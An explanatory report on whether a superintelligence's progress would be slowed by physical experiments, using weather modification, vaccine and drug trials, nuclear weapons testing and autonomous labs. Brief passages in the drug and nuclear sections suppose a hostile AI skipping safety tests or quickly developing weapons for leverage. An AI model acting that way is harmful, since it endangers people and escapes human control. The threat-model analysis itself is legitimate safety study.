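Each patch could be smaller than 1,000 square km, whereas an earlier study of weakening hurricanes by cooling the sea put the area at about 100,000. But the air in the patch had to lose about 0.5 grams of vapour per kilogram, which over 1,000 square km and a depth of 500 metres is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. The location also changed every hour. A thin chemical film on the sea could in principle prevent that much evaporation, since such films have halved evaporation under ideal conditions. Nobody has shown that a film would survive a hurricane's waves, or that ships or aircraft could keep moving it to the right place.

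The simulated controller also had advantages that a real one would lack. It received precise hourly measurements every 10 km around the storm. Its forecasts came from the same model that simulated the storm, so it had the physics exactly right, though it could be wrong about the storm's current state. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that cyclones can be controlled in practice, and they leave the method's success rate to later work.

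### Searching for nudges with AI weather models

AI models make it much faster to search for small changes in the atmosphere that would alter the weather. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) describe what they believe is the first attempt to use an AI model to find changes that reduce rain. They applied GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, to all 219 events worldwide in 2022 that passed their threshold for extreme rain. For each event, they searched for changes in temperature and wind that would reduce the predicted rain over the next 12 hours. Each search took about eight seconds.

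A search for changes that lower the predicted rain will exploit any flaws in the AI model as readily as real properties of the atmosphere. When the team used a method originally designed to deceive forecasting models, the predicted rain in the target area fell by 95%. In some cases the rain vanished from the forecast, with no increase nearby. The method also made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, where they should have little influence on this kind of rain.

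The team's own method keeps the altered forecast close to the kinds of weather that GenCast has learned. It reduced the rain by 31% to 85%, depending on the strength of the nudge, and some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, as one would expect. When the team applied the same nudges to a second AI model, GraphCast, the rain decreased clearly in examples from India and Brazil but only partly in one from Japan. This is limited support, because the two models learned from the same kind of data and may share mistakes. The team has not yet tried the nudges in a physics-based model, where they might quickly die away.

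*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026), a study of cyclone tracks, used the AI model FuXi to search for the small changes that would grow fastest in twelve storms. The study did check these changes in a physics-based model, where they also grew, so AI models can find real sensitivities. Knowing where a storm is sensitive helps people decide where to take more measurements, even if nobody can push the air there.

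| Simulated experiment | Change to the air | What it takes for granted | Possible device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, Hurricane Iniki | Instant changes to temperature, wind and other properties over a wide region | Perfect knowledge of the atmosphere and its future | Microwaves from orbit |
| Sawada and colleagues, idealised cyclone | Drier air near the sea, in a new place each hour | Dense hourly measurements and a model with the right physics | Film on the sea, cooler water or machines that collect vapour |
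| Ueyama and colleagues, extreme rain | Smooth changes to temperature and wind at many heights | That the atmosphere would respond as GenCast does | None known |

If an intervention leaves the air in a state that also occurs naturally, an AI model may well predict the result, because its training data include similar cases. Its predictions are less trustworthy for a film that reduces evaporation from the sea, because in the training data strong wind over warm water always comes with heavy evaporation. Cloud seeding is harder still, because WeatherNext's 84 values include neither silver iodide nor supercooled water. A physics-based model can represent such things, but only as well as scientists understand them, and limited understanding was the weak point of the seeding simulations in Wyoming.

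A superintelligence could search through millions of small weather interventions and use physics-based models to reject most of them, but it would still have to try the rest on real weather. As Ueyama and colleagues point out, there are no observations of the effects of untried interventions.

### A 20-minute cloud over Toyama Bay

Much of this research belongs to Japan's Moonshot programme, which is exploring ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. In January 2026 the programme did field work over Toyama Bay, on the country's west coast. In *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations*, Kotsuki, Yasunaga and colleagues (2026) examined whether people on the ground could guide an aircraft to a suitable cloud before the cloud disappeared.

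A weather satellite took a picture every 2.5 minutes, but each picture reached the team 5 to 10 minutes later. A phased-array radar scanned the sky electronically, so it could update its map of rain and snow within about 60 km every 60 seconds. The aircraft had no internet connection, so the ground team directed it by voice.

On 13 January a small cloud began to form at about 11:00. The team saw it on their screens at 11:05 and called the aircraft at once. The crew reached the cloud at 11:15 and released dry ice for three and a half minutes. The cloud was breaking up by 11:20 and had almost gone by 11:25. Kotsuki and colleagues count this as a success because the aircraft arrived in time, and they estimate that a further delay of ten minutes would have made the flight useless. But finding and reaching the cloud took 15 minutes, which left only about five for seeding to work before the cloud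 was breaking up. In the Sierra Nevada experiments, heavier precipitation did not reach the ground until 35 to 60 minutes after seeding.

Better engineering could remove much of that delay. Satellite pictures could arrive sooner, aircraft could receive data directly, and drones could wait near places where clouds tend to form. An AI that predicted which clouds were about to grow would also help, because the team found ordinary weather models of little use for choosing a target minutes ahead.

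The flights did not show that seeding changed the weather, and the team had planned them to avoid a noticeable effect. For safety, they limited the dry ice to 30 kg, after simulations with two models indicated that this amount was unlikely to have a substantial effect. They also held two public briefings and published their rules for cancelling a flight. When the cloud broke up, they attributed the breakup to natural causes.

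The programme's longer-term idea is to overseed clouds at sea so that dangerous storms drop less rain on land. Kotsuki and colleagues write that testing this will require larger, carefully controlled releases. The releases will have to be large enough for their effect to be distinguishable from natural variability, and a mistake at that size could make somebody's weather worse.

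## Vaccines and drugs designed quickly but tested slowly

Like weather researchers, people who test medicines have to tell a treatment's effect from natural variability, but they can treat thousands of patients at once instead of waiting for the next storm. This makes some medical trials very fast. Moderna designed a COVID-19 vaccine in two days and regulators authorized it eleven months later, and British doctors needed less than 100 days to show that an old drug saved lives. Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is taking much longer. Insilico designed it in 18 months and expects approval in 2030, more than nine years later.

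### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January the American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. The vaccine contains mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike protein from the virus's surface. A person's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to attack it. Older methods require a manufacturer to grow a weakened virus or produce its proteins, but Moderna could start from the sequence alone.

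Designing the vaccine took only two days because researchers had already spent years studying mRNA and the shape of spike proteins. The AI weather models also depended on slow work that people had already done.

Making the vaccine took longer than designing it. The first batch for human use was ready on 7 February, according to PPD, a company that runs clinical trials. Moderna shipped it on 24 February, after testing, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 63 days after Moderna chose the sequence.

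Another 133 days passed before the large trial, called COVE, began on 27 July. Moderna (2020) wrote in its development plan that it first needed safety and antibody results from early volunteers after their second dose, a safety report from a mid-sized trial, and evidence that the vaccine protected animals from infection without making the disease worse. Some of that time went to steps that had to happen in sequence, because researchers should test a dose on a few people before choosing it for 30,000.

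Moderna overlapped the steps where it could. It finished enrolling participants in the mid-sized trial on 8 July and started COVE 19 days later, without waiting out the 28 days between doses. Its president, Hoge (2021), recalled in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* that the company was also preparing for success before it had any proof that the vaccine worked. Preparing early saves months if the vaccine works, but the company loses money if the vaccine fails.

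### Waiting for 196 people to fall ill

The COVE trial enrolled 30,420 volunteers at 99 American sites and randomly gave half of them the vaccine and half a placebo. Volunteers in both groups received two injections 28 days apart, and *From Bench to the Clinic* explains that the researchers counted an illness only if it began at least 14 days after the second. However fast anyone worked, a volunteer could not add a case to the main result until 42 days after the first injection.

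After that, the researchers had to wait for people to catch the virus in daily life. COVE was an event-driven trial, in which the main analysis takes place once a set number of participants have fallen ill, not on a set date. Roughly,

waiting time = cases needed / (people in the trial × rate at which they fall ill)

The virus was spreading widely in the United States that autumn, which shortened the COVE trial. If infections had been half as common, the trial would have needed about twice as long or twice as many volunteers.

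The main analysis included 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was roughly 1 − 11/185, or 94%. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* gives a 95% confidence interval of 89.3% to 96.8%. Only about 1.2% of the placebo group had fallen ill, so the trial needed tens of thousands of people to produce about 200 cases.

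The vaccine's effect was so strong that far fewer cases would have been enough to show it worked. If it had done nothing, each case would have been equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of at most one of the first 20 coming from the vaccine group would have been about 1 in 50,000. After those 20 cases, the efficacy could still have been as low as about two-thirds, and the later cases narrowed the estimate. In Wyoming, by contrast, 118 storms were not enough to show whether seeding added any snow. The comparison supports Amodei's argument that strong treatments can have short trials.

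Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, so an AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Moderna applied for emergency authorisation on 30 November and received it on 18 December, 340 days after settling the design.

### RECOVERY and a modest effect

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that doctors have used for decades to reduce inflammation. Inflammation can damage the lungs of people with severe COVID-19, but steroids also weaken the immune system, so doctors did not know early in the pandemic whether they would help or harm these patients. The University of Oxford set up the RECOVERY trial to test dexamethasone and several other treatments in 176 hospital organisations of Britain's National Health Service.

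According to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, 11,303 patients joined the trial between 19 March and 8 June 2020. The trial randomly assigned 2,104 of them to dexamethasone for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care alone, while the rest received other treatments. In mid-June, the trial's leaders announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths. *Dexamethasone in hospitalized patients with covid-19* (2020) reports the final results. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group died, compared with 25.7% of the usual-care group, or about one death prevented for every 36 patients treated.

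The benefit was valuable but hard to detect, because about a quarter of the patients died in either group. By the rule of thumb for trial sizes, reliably detecting a difference of 2.8 percentage points takes about 3,750 patients per group. A Brazilian trial called CoDEX had only 299 patients in total. *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19* reports that CoDEX patients given dexamethasone spent more days alive and off a ventilator (6.6 against 4.0), but the difference in deaths was not significant. At RECOVERY's death rates, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 14 points.

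In *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*, French researchers count six other randomised trials that found no difference in deaths with steroids. A pooled analysis found fewer deaths, but its result depended heavily on the RECOVERY trial. Other researchers stopped their steroid trials once RECOVERY had reported, so the answer came sooner but with less independent confirmation.

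RECOVERY grew so large partly because hospitals had little to do. Doctors could enrol patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19, did not have to give a placebo, and mainly had to record whether each patient was alive after 28 days. Several treatments shared one usual-care group, so new treatments did not need their own. An independent committee checked the results as they came in, and the organisers could add or drop treatments, as *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* describes. Eleven days before the dexamethasone announcement, the organisers had reported that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine did not work.

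On average, each of the 176 organisations enrolled less than one patient a day. At that pace, one organisation would have taken about 40 years to enrol the 6,425 patients in the dexamethasone comparison, but together they did it in 12 weeks. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by running tests in parallel, and it required good coordination more than scientific insight.

The simple design had drawbacks. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* lists several limits, including that doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. That knowledge can easily bias a judgement about whether a patient feels better but not the record of whether a patient died, though it might have affected the rest of the patient's care.

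The drug also helped the sickest patients most, reducing the risk of death by 36% in patients on ventilators and by 18% in those receiving only oxygen. A researcher who understood the disease well enough to predict this could have started with the sickest patients, where a smaller trial might have been enough. That trial would still have needed to be larger than CoDEX, which enrolled only patients in intensive care.

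### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software searched for a treatment. One program combined data from patients' tissue with published research and ranked the proteins that a drug might block. It ranked TNIK first, which nobody had tried to block in this disease. A second program proposed molecules that would fit a pocket in TNIK. The early molecules blocked the protein but dissolved poorly and broke down too fast, so the chemists had to improve them.

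Insilico Medicine's *First Generative AI Drug Begins Phase II Trials with Patients* (2023) says that the company made 79 molecules and chose the 55th. The company took 18 months to reach a candidate, compared with an industry average that it puts at two and a half to four years. The table combines the company's dates with the schedule in Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

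| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About August 2019 | Project starts, and Insilico picks TNIK by the end of the year |
| February 2021 | Insilico chooses the molecule |
| November 2021 | First people take it, eight healthy volunteers in Australia |
| January 2023 | First results from a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers |
| June 2023 | First patients join the Phase 2a trial |
| August 2024 | Last patient finishes Phase 2a |
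| 9 September 2026 | First patient receives a dose in Phase 3 |
| November 2028 | Last patient joins Phase 3 (planned) |
| December 2029 | First results (planned) |
| March 2030 | Application for approval (planned) |
| September 2030 | Approval (planned) |

Insilico Medicine (2026) calls the Phase 3 trial the world's first for a drug created with generative AI. Under the company's schedule, approval would come about four years after the trial's first dose. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a company has a drug candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

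In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers mainly wanted to check safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that average capacity rose by 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml) and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 patients on placebo (−116.1 to +75.6 ml).

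The fair comparison is between the drug and the placebo. A rough calculation from their two intervals gives a difference of about 119 ml, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 245 ml. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 ml, so a difference of 119 ml would be substantial, but the interval also includes no effect. The highest dose was also the best of three, so its result may be partly due to chance. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial but weak evidence that the drug works.

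The safety results were similarly uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose and three of the 17 on placebo. *TechBio 3.0* reports that none of the events in the high-dose group were related to the treatment. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping the drug.

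Phase 3 will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. If the trial splits them evenly and patients vary as much as they did in Phase 2a, it could reliably detect a difference as small as about 60 ml, half of what Phase 2a suggested. Patients will probably vary more over a year, so the smallest detectable difference may be larger.

### Where the time went

The parts of each project overlapped, so the times in this table do not add up to a total.

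| Part of the work | Moderna's vaccine | Dexamethasone | Rentosertib | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 2 days, after years of earlier research | Almost none, as the drug existed | Much of the first 18 months | AI |
| Making | 25 days for the first batch, then 17 to test and ship it | None | 79 molecules, within the same 18 months | Money, better equipment and AI that needs fewer attempts |
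| Recruiting | 30,420 people at 99 sites | 12 weeks at 176 hospital organisations | 9 months for Phase 2a, 26 planned for Phase 3 | More sites and simpler entry rules |
| Biological waiting | 42 days before a case could count, then the wait for infections | 28 days per patient | 12 weeks per patient, then 52 | A different kind of test |
| Review | 18 days | None before doctors could prescribe it | 6 months planned | Changed rules and more reviewers |

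If an AI had designed rentosertib in a day, the planned approval would move from September 2030 to March 2029. Faster recruitment could save slightly more time. Insilico expects to need about 50 sites, so each would enrol one patient about every four months. At that rate, 200 sites would finish recruiting in less than seven months instead of 26, if they could find enough patients with a fairly rare disease.

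Another 25 months passed between the last patient in Phase 2a and the first in Phase 3. Insilico used that time to publish its results, continue a similar trial in the United States and plan the next one. Little of this work had to take so long for biological reasons, and a well-funded company with very capable AI could probably have done it much faster.

The year of treatment is harder to shorten. If a drug's benefit builds up steadily, the difference between the groups is more than four times as large after 52 weeks as after 12. A 12-week trial would then need about 19 times as many patients, or roughly 6,000, to be equally sensitive, and it still would not show whether the benefit lasts a year.

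AI could help most by reducing the number of drugs that fail. Ren and colleagues note that a company that picks the wrong target often finds out only in Phase 2, years later. According to AJMC, Zhavoronkov and colleagues acknowledged that drugs found with AI have generally failed in Phase 2 about as often as others. If AI could predict those failures, companies could avoid whole trials as well as save months of design.

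A company can also test many drug candidates at once. By July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) had nominated 31 candidates, 13 of which had clearance for human trials. Each candidate still has to go through its own tests, but testing many at once makes a success more likely in any given year.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a disease instead of waiting for natural infections. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers fell ill and the vaccine were as good as Moderna's, a trial with 40 people in each group would have about 20 cases among the unvaccinated and one among the vaccinated. Those 80 people would provide about as much evidence that the vaccine works as the first 20 or so cases in COVE.

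A challenge trial could finish in about nine weeks, allowing six weeks for the vaccine to take effect and three to watch for illness. The COVE trial took 18 weeks from its first dose to Moderna's application. A challenge trial could also start earlier, because it needs far fewer doses and volunteers. But researchers would first have to prepare the virus and find a dose that reliably infects people without making them dangerously ill.

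A challenge trial in 2020 would have exposed people to a new disease with no reliable cure, so researchers would have had to choose young, healthy volunteers. Their results may not apply to the people most at risk. In COVE, efficacy was 95.6% in adults under 65 and 86.4% in older ones, though the older group had few cases, so chance may explain part of the gap. A challenge trial could still have shown early which vaccines were worth making in bulk, but 40 vaccinated people would have been too few to reveal much about rare side effects.

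### Better models and late harms

Better biological models could also shorten the wait by predicting a slow outcome from a fast measurement. The COVE researchers took blood from volunteers 28 days after the second dose, and *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies* describes how scientists used such samples to study the link between antibodies and protection. Once scientists know which antibody levels protect people, they can judge a similar vaccine in weeks. But to learn those levels, they first needed a trial in which people caught the disease.

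Insilico may have found a fast way to measure whether a drug for lung scarring works. In its Phase 2a trial, blood levels of a protein involved in making scar tissue fell most in patients on the highest dose, and patients with larger falls tended to gain more lung function. If these results hold up, a blood test might identify a useless drug within weeks. Researchers would still have to follow patients for a year or more, at least once, to check that the test predicts how patients fare. A very capable AI could then reuse the test for many drugs, so the slow trial would delay the first drug much more than later ones.

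Animal tests are a less reliable shortcut. Researchers can scar the lungs of mice with a toxic drug in about three weeks, whereas the human disease develops over years. At the higher doses, rentosertib reduced the scarred area in mice by more than 75%, but Ren and colleagues write that earlier targets for this disease had not led to effective treatments in patients. An AI might build a far better model of the human body, but it would need measurements from people to build the model and further measurements to check it.

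Even a perfect early test of whether a drug works would not show whether it causes harm. Some harms are rare. If none of COVE's roughly 15,000 vaccinated volunteers had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 5,000. Enrolling more people can reveal rarer harms, but a two-month trial cannot detect a harm that takes two years to develop, however many people join it.

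COVE's main safety results covered a median of about two months after vaccination. The researchers planned to follow volunteers for up to two years, according to *Initial analysis of viral dynamics and circulating viral variants*. But once regulators authorised the vaccine, the placebo group could get it too, and *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that this made a long blinded comparison impossible. Giving up that comparison was reasonable when the virus was killing thousands of people a day.

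Regulators could similarly approve other drugs on early evidence and watch for harms afterwards. That makes more sense for a drug that treats a fatal lung disease than for one that healthy people take to prevent a mild disease. An AI that didn't care whom it hurt could skip the safety tests, but it would still have to wait to find out whether its drug worked.

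## Nuclear weapons built with few full tests

The developers of the first nuclear weapons spent very little time waiting for test results. They carried out one full test before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and the bomb that destroyed the city was a type that had never been fully tested. This is the strongest historical evidence that theory and a few experiments can give decisive power quickly. American scientists have since seen confident predictions fail, but for more than thirty years they have maintained the country's weapons with simulations and no full tests.

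### Three years from programme to use

Scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build a weapon from it, officially began on 13 August 1942, according to the National Park Service. The project developed two types of bomb, one using uranium and the other plutonium. On 16 July 1945 its scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later, and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days after that. The Hiroshima bombing came just under three years after the project's official start.

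The scientists tested the plutonium design because it was complicated and they were not sure it would work. Before the test, called Trinity, their guesses in a betting pool ranged from complete failure to 45 kilotons, the energy of 45,000 tons of TNT. The explosion released about 25 kilotons. The scientists trusted the uranium design without a full test because it was much simpler. A test would also have used up nearly all their enriched uranium.

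The project still depended on many smaller experiments. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, had hoped to use the simpler design for plutonium as well. In 1944, measurements of the first plutonium from a reactor ruled that out, and the laboratory had to reorganise around the harder design. Nobody could have made those measurements before a reactor had produced the plutonium.

### Where the money went

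Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945, which came to about $1.9 billion.

| Part of the project | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (weapon design) | $74 million | 4% |
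| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos. Money is an imperfect guide to time, since an expensive factory can be quick to build. But the project didn't have enough plutonium for Trinity, or enough uranium for its first bomb, until the summer of 1945. If Los Alamos had finished its designs a year earlier, it would have had too little material to build the bombs.

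A superintelligence could therefore have shortened the project mainly by finding a faster way to produce the material. Oak Ridge had three plants that each enriched uranium in a different way, so knowing the best method in advance would have saved a lot of money. That knowledge would have saved time only if people could then have built the best plant sooner.

### Why one test was enough

Scientists could answer the main question of the Trinity test in seconds because the effect was enormous compared with natural variability. They needed no control group because deserts don't explode naturally. If the nuclear reaction had failed, the blast would have been thousands of times weaker. Under the rule of thumb for trial sizes, the number of cases needed falls with the square of the ratio of the effect to the standard deviation.

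| Effect divided by standard deviation | Cases per group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | Seeding adds 5% to storms whose snowfall varies by 50% |
| 0.2 | 400 | Seeding adds 10% to the same storms |
| 0.83 | 23 | Seeding cuts a hurricane's top wind by 10%, when the natural change varies by 12% |
| 4 or more | 1 | A nuclear explosion |

One successful test shows that a design can work but not how often it will. To be 95% confident that a design works at least 90% of the time, engineers would need 29 successes in a row, because a design that works exactly 90% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing all 29 tests (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

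Miller (2025), a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, explains in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that nobody ever tested these weapons enough to measure their reliability statistically, even when full tests were routine. He writes that the tested devices almost always differed from the weapons in service, sometimes a great deal. Experts gained confidence in the weapons by weighing the test results together with calculations, smaller experiments and the design's margin for error. That may not satisfy a government that wants to rely on its weapons for decades, but someone who needs leverage quickly may be content with one success.

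### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that its designers expected five to six megatons (millions of tons of TNT), while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives a prediction of six to seven. The device produced 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they had planned, and the test is still the largest the United States has conducted. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban nuclear tests.

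The device used a new kind of fuel. Its designers assumed that one part of the fuel would contribute almost nothing, so they left its reaction out of their calculations. That part did react in the explosion, and it added a great deal of energy. The first big thermonuclear test, in 1952, had not exposed the mistake because that device used a different fuel. Repeating the calculation on a faster computer would not have exposed it either, because every version would have left out the same reaction. The simulations of cloud seeding in Wyoming had the same weakness.

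More careful reasoning might have prevented the error. The laws of physics known in 1954 allowed the reaction, so someone who listed every possible reaction and checked which ones physicists had measured could have noticed that this one was missing. A laboratory experiment on a small sample could then have measured it without an explosion. A superintelligence would be much better at this kind of checking, but it would still have to recognise which of the thousands of assumptions behind a complicated design needed a measurement.

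Bravo's designers were also lucky that their mistake made the explosion larger, since an overlooked process that absorbed energy could have ruined the device. In 1974 Miller joined a team at Livermore whose design used new concepts that the available design tools could not handle, and it did not perform as expected. Under his leadership, the team developed, built and tested a completely different design in about four months, and it worked as intended. The factories and the test site already existed, so the failure delayed the team by months rather than years.

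### Simulation since 1992

The United States carried out its last full nuclear test in September 1992. Since then it has relied on stockpile stewardship, in which engineers inspect ageing weapons, scientists do laboratory experiments and computers simulate the explosions. Brumfiel (2025) reported for the broadcaster NPR on a supercomputer at Livermore that can make more than two quintillion (2 × 10¹⁸) calculations a second. Rob Neely, who heads weapon simulation there, called it "the new test facility".

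The scientists check the simulations against old and new measurements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* counts more than 1,000 earlier American tests, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) puts the number in Nevada alone at 928. These tests gave less information than one might expect from so many. Scientists could work out the total energy of an explosion, but their instruments rarely showed what had happened inside the device.

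Laboratory experiments supply some of the missing detail. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes how scientists compress substitutes for plutonium until they behave like liquids. They also compress plutonium itself in subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Other machines, including powerful lasers, reproduce the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion on a small scale. In *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century* (Mason, 2026), the director of Los Alamos says such experiments ensure that the models "aren't just video games", and he thinks AI needs the same checking.

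Miller gives a good reason to trust today's simulations more than those of the testing era. Designers used to adjust a simulation to fit each test, and tests of closely related devices often needed different adjustments. A model that needs a new adjustment for every case is little use for predicting the next one. With computers about ten million times as powerful, scientists can now often match whole categories of past tests without changing the settings much, though they still have no single approach that reproduces every test.

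Weapons scientists also drew on old data for one of their most notable successes. For decades, simulations of past tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy, which says that energy cannot be created or destroyed. According to Miller, scientists solved the puzzle with better theory, better simulations and new experiments, without a new full test. Reusing old data helped, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but the scientists also needed some new observations.

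Miller also credits the same methods with ignition at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, where in December 2022 a tiny capsule of fuel released more fusion energy than a laser had delivered to it. That success is weaker evidence that the methods can get things right the first time. Simulations had predicted ignition within a few years of the facility's opening in 2009, but scientists fell well short at first and needed another decade of experiments, even though they had some of the world's best computers and could repeat the experiment many times.

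### What officials say they can certify

Each year the directors of the three American weapons laboratories assess whether any problem requires a full test. At Sandia, one of these laboratories, three independent teams make their own assessments to catch anything the staff have missed (Sandia Lab News, 2025). Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, told Kimball and Giacomo (2023) in *Managing an Arsenal Without Nuclear Testing* that about 27 years of these reviews had never found a technical reason to test. She would not guarantee that none would ever arise.

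Nobody has exploded one of the ageing warheads to check the experts' judgements, so these 27 years of reviews don't show that the judgements were correct. Many of the experts also work for the laboratories whose methods they are judging. But their question is fairly easy. They mostly have to decide whether age or a replacement part has changed a design that worked in earlier tests, and they can measure many of those changes directly.

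Miller names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories. He considers the approach valid only while changes stay close to past test data and leave enough margin for error. For example, the Department of Energy (2023) says that the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, will not need a full test, and that all its key nuclear components will be based on designs that are already deployed or that earlier tests covered. Physics Today's *Take your pick* reports that many experts think a warhead with new nuclear components would need an underground test first. The Arms Control Association (2025), which campaigns against testing, argues that a country cannot confidently develop more advanced types of warhead without tests.

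Some people think even the existing warheads need full tests. Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* quotes Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, who wrote in 2024 that the United States must test new weapons "in the real world", not just with computer models. Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* (2025) reports that Trump ordered new tests in the autumn of 2025, but that his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said they would be "noncritical" tests of weapon parts. In May 2026 Wright said there was no need for explosive testing but that the president could still choose it, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026).

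New warheads still take many years to produce, even without full tests. Officials presented the W93 to Congress in 2020, and Los Alamos National Laboratory expects it to enter service in the mid-2030s. Miller blames the industry that makes the parts and the way the government manages the work, rather than the lack of tests. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog, reports that both design laboratories say they have made warhead design calculations 20 times faster. If manufacturing and approvals take up most of the roughly fifteen years, faster calculations will bring the date forward only slightly.

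### Getting a new technology right the first time

The uranium bomb was a new technology that worked on its first full trial. Miller remarks that almost all modern aircraft also fly as designed the first time, though their makers then test them extensively. In such cases engineers can measure the parts separately, know the laws that govern how the parts work together, and leave a margin for error. A superintelligence could probably do all of this better than people, so it should need fewer full tests.

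A superintelligent AI would have the most trouble where earlier experiments offered little guidance. Bravo's designers were using a new fuel, Miller's colleagues were using new concepts, and the scientists at the ignition facility were trying to produce conditions that no laboratory had reached. Anyone building molecular nanotechnology would have nothing like the 1,000 tests that today's weapon designers can consult. They would have to measure many of the parts before they could trust a design for the whole.

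But an AI would not have to succeed the first time to advance quickly. If each attempt took four months, as Miller's second design did, it could make nine attempts in three years and learn from each failure. That pace is realistic only for a technology whose success is obvious and whose parts are quick to make. Cloud seeding was held back because it took so long to find out whether it worked. Many weapons have effects that are easy to see, so this problem would do little to delay a hostile AI developing them. Getting the materials and factories to build them could take much longer.

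## Laboratories run by AI

In an autonomous laboratory, AI software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. One round of tests can take less than a day, compared with the four months Miller's team at Livermore needed for its second design. These laboratories run far more experiments than people could run by hand. On a set of computer-based research tasks, an AI has also chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts. The time this saves in physical work depends on how long the samples take to react and whether the measurements can show what the robots made.

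### The loop

Every autonomous laboratory repeats much the same cycle, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes. Software proposes an experiment based on the results so far and translates it into instructions for the machines. Robots make the sample, instruments measure it, and the software interprets the measurement and chooses the next experiment.

Many AI-run laboratories use Bayesian optimisation to choose which recipe to try next. A statistical model predicts the result of each untried recipe and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software then picks recipes that look promising or whose results would improve the model's predictions a lot. Some laboratories now leave the choice to large language models, which can also draw on published research.

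AI can save time by shortening each cycle, by testing more samples in each one, or by reaching the goal in fewer cycles.

### Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and baking them. The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days.

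*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory worked. Software trained on more than 33,000 published procedures suggested up to five recipes for each target material. Robots mixed and baked the powders, and an X-ray machine recorded a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Other software compared this pattern with the one calculated for the target. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program proposed new recipes. It recorded which ingredients had reacted with each other and skipped recipes that would only lead to the same intermediate products, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

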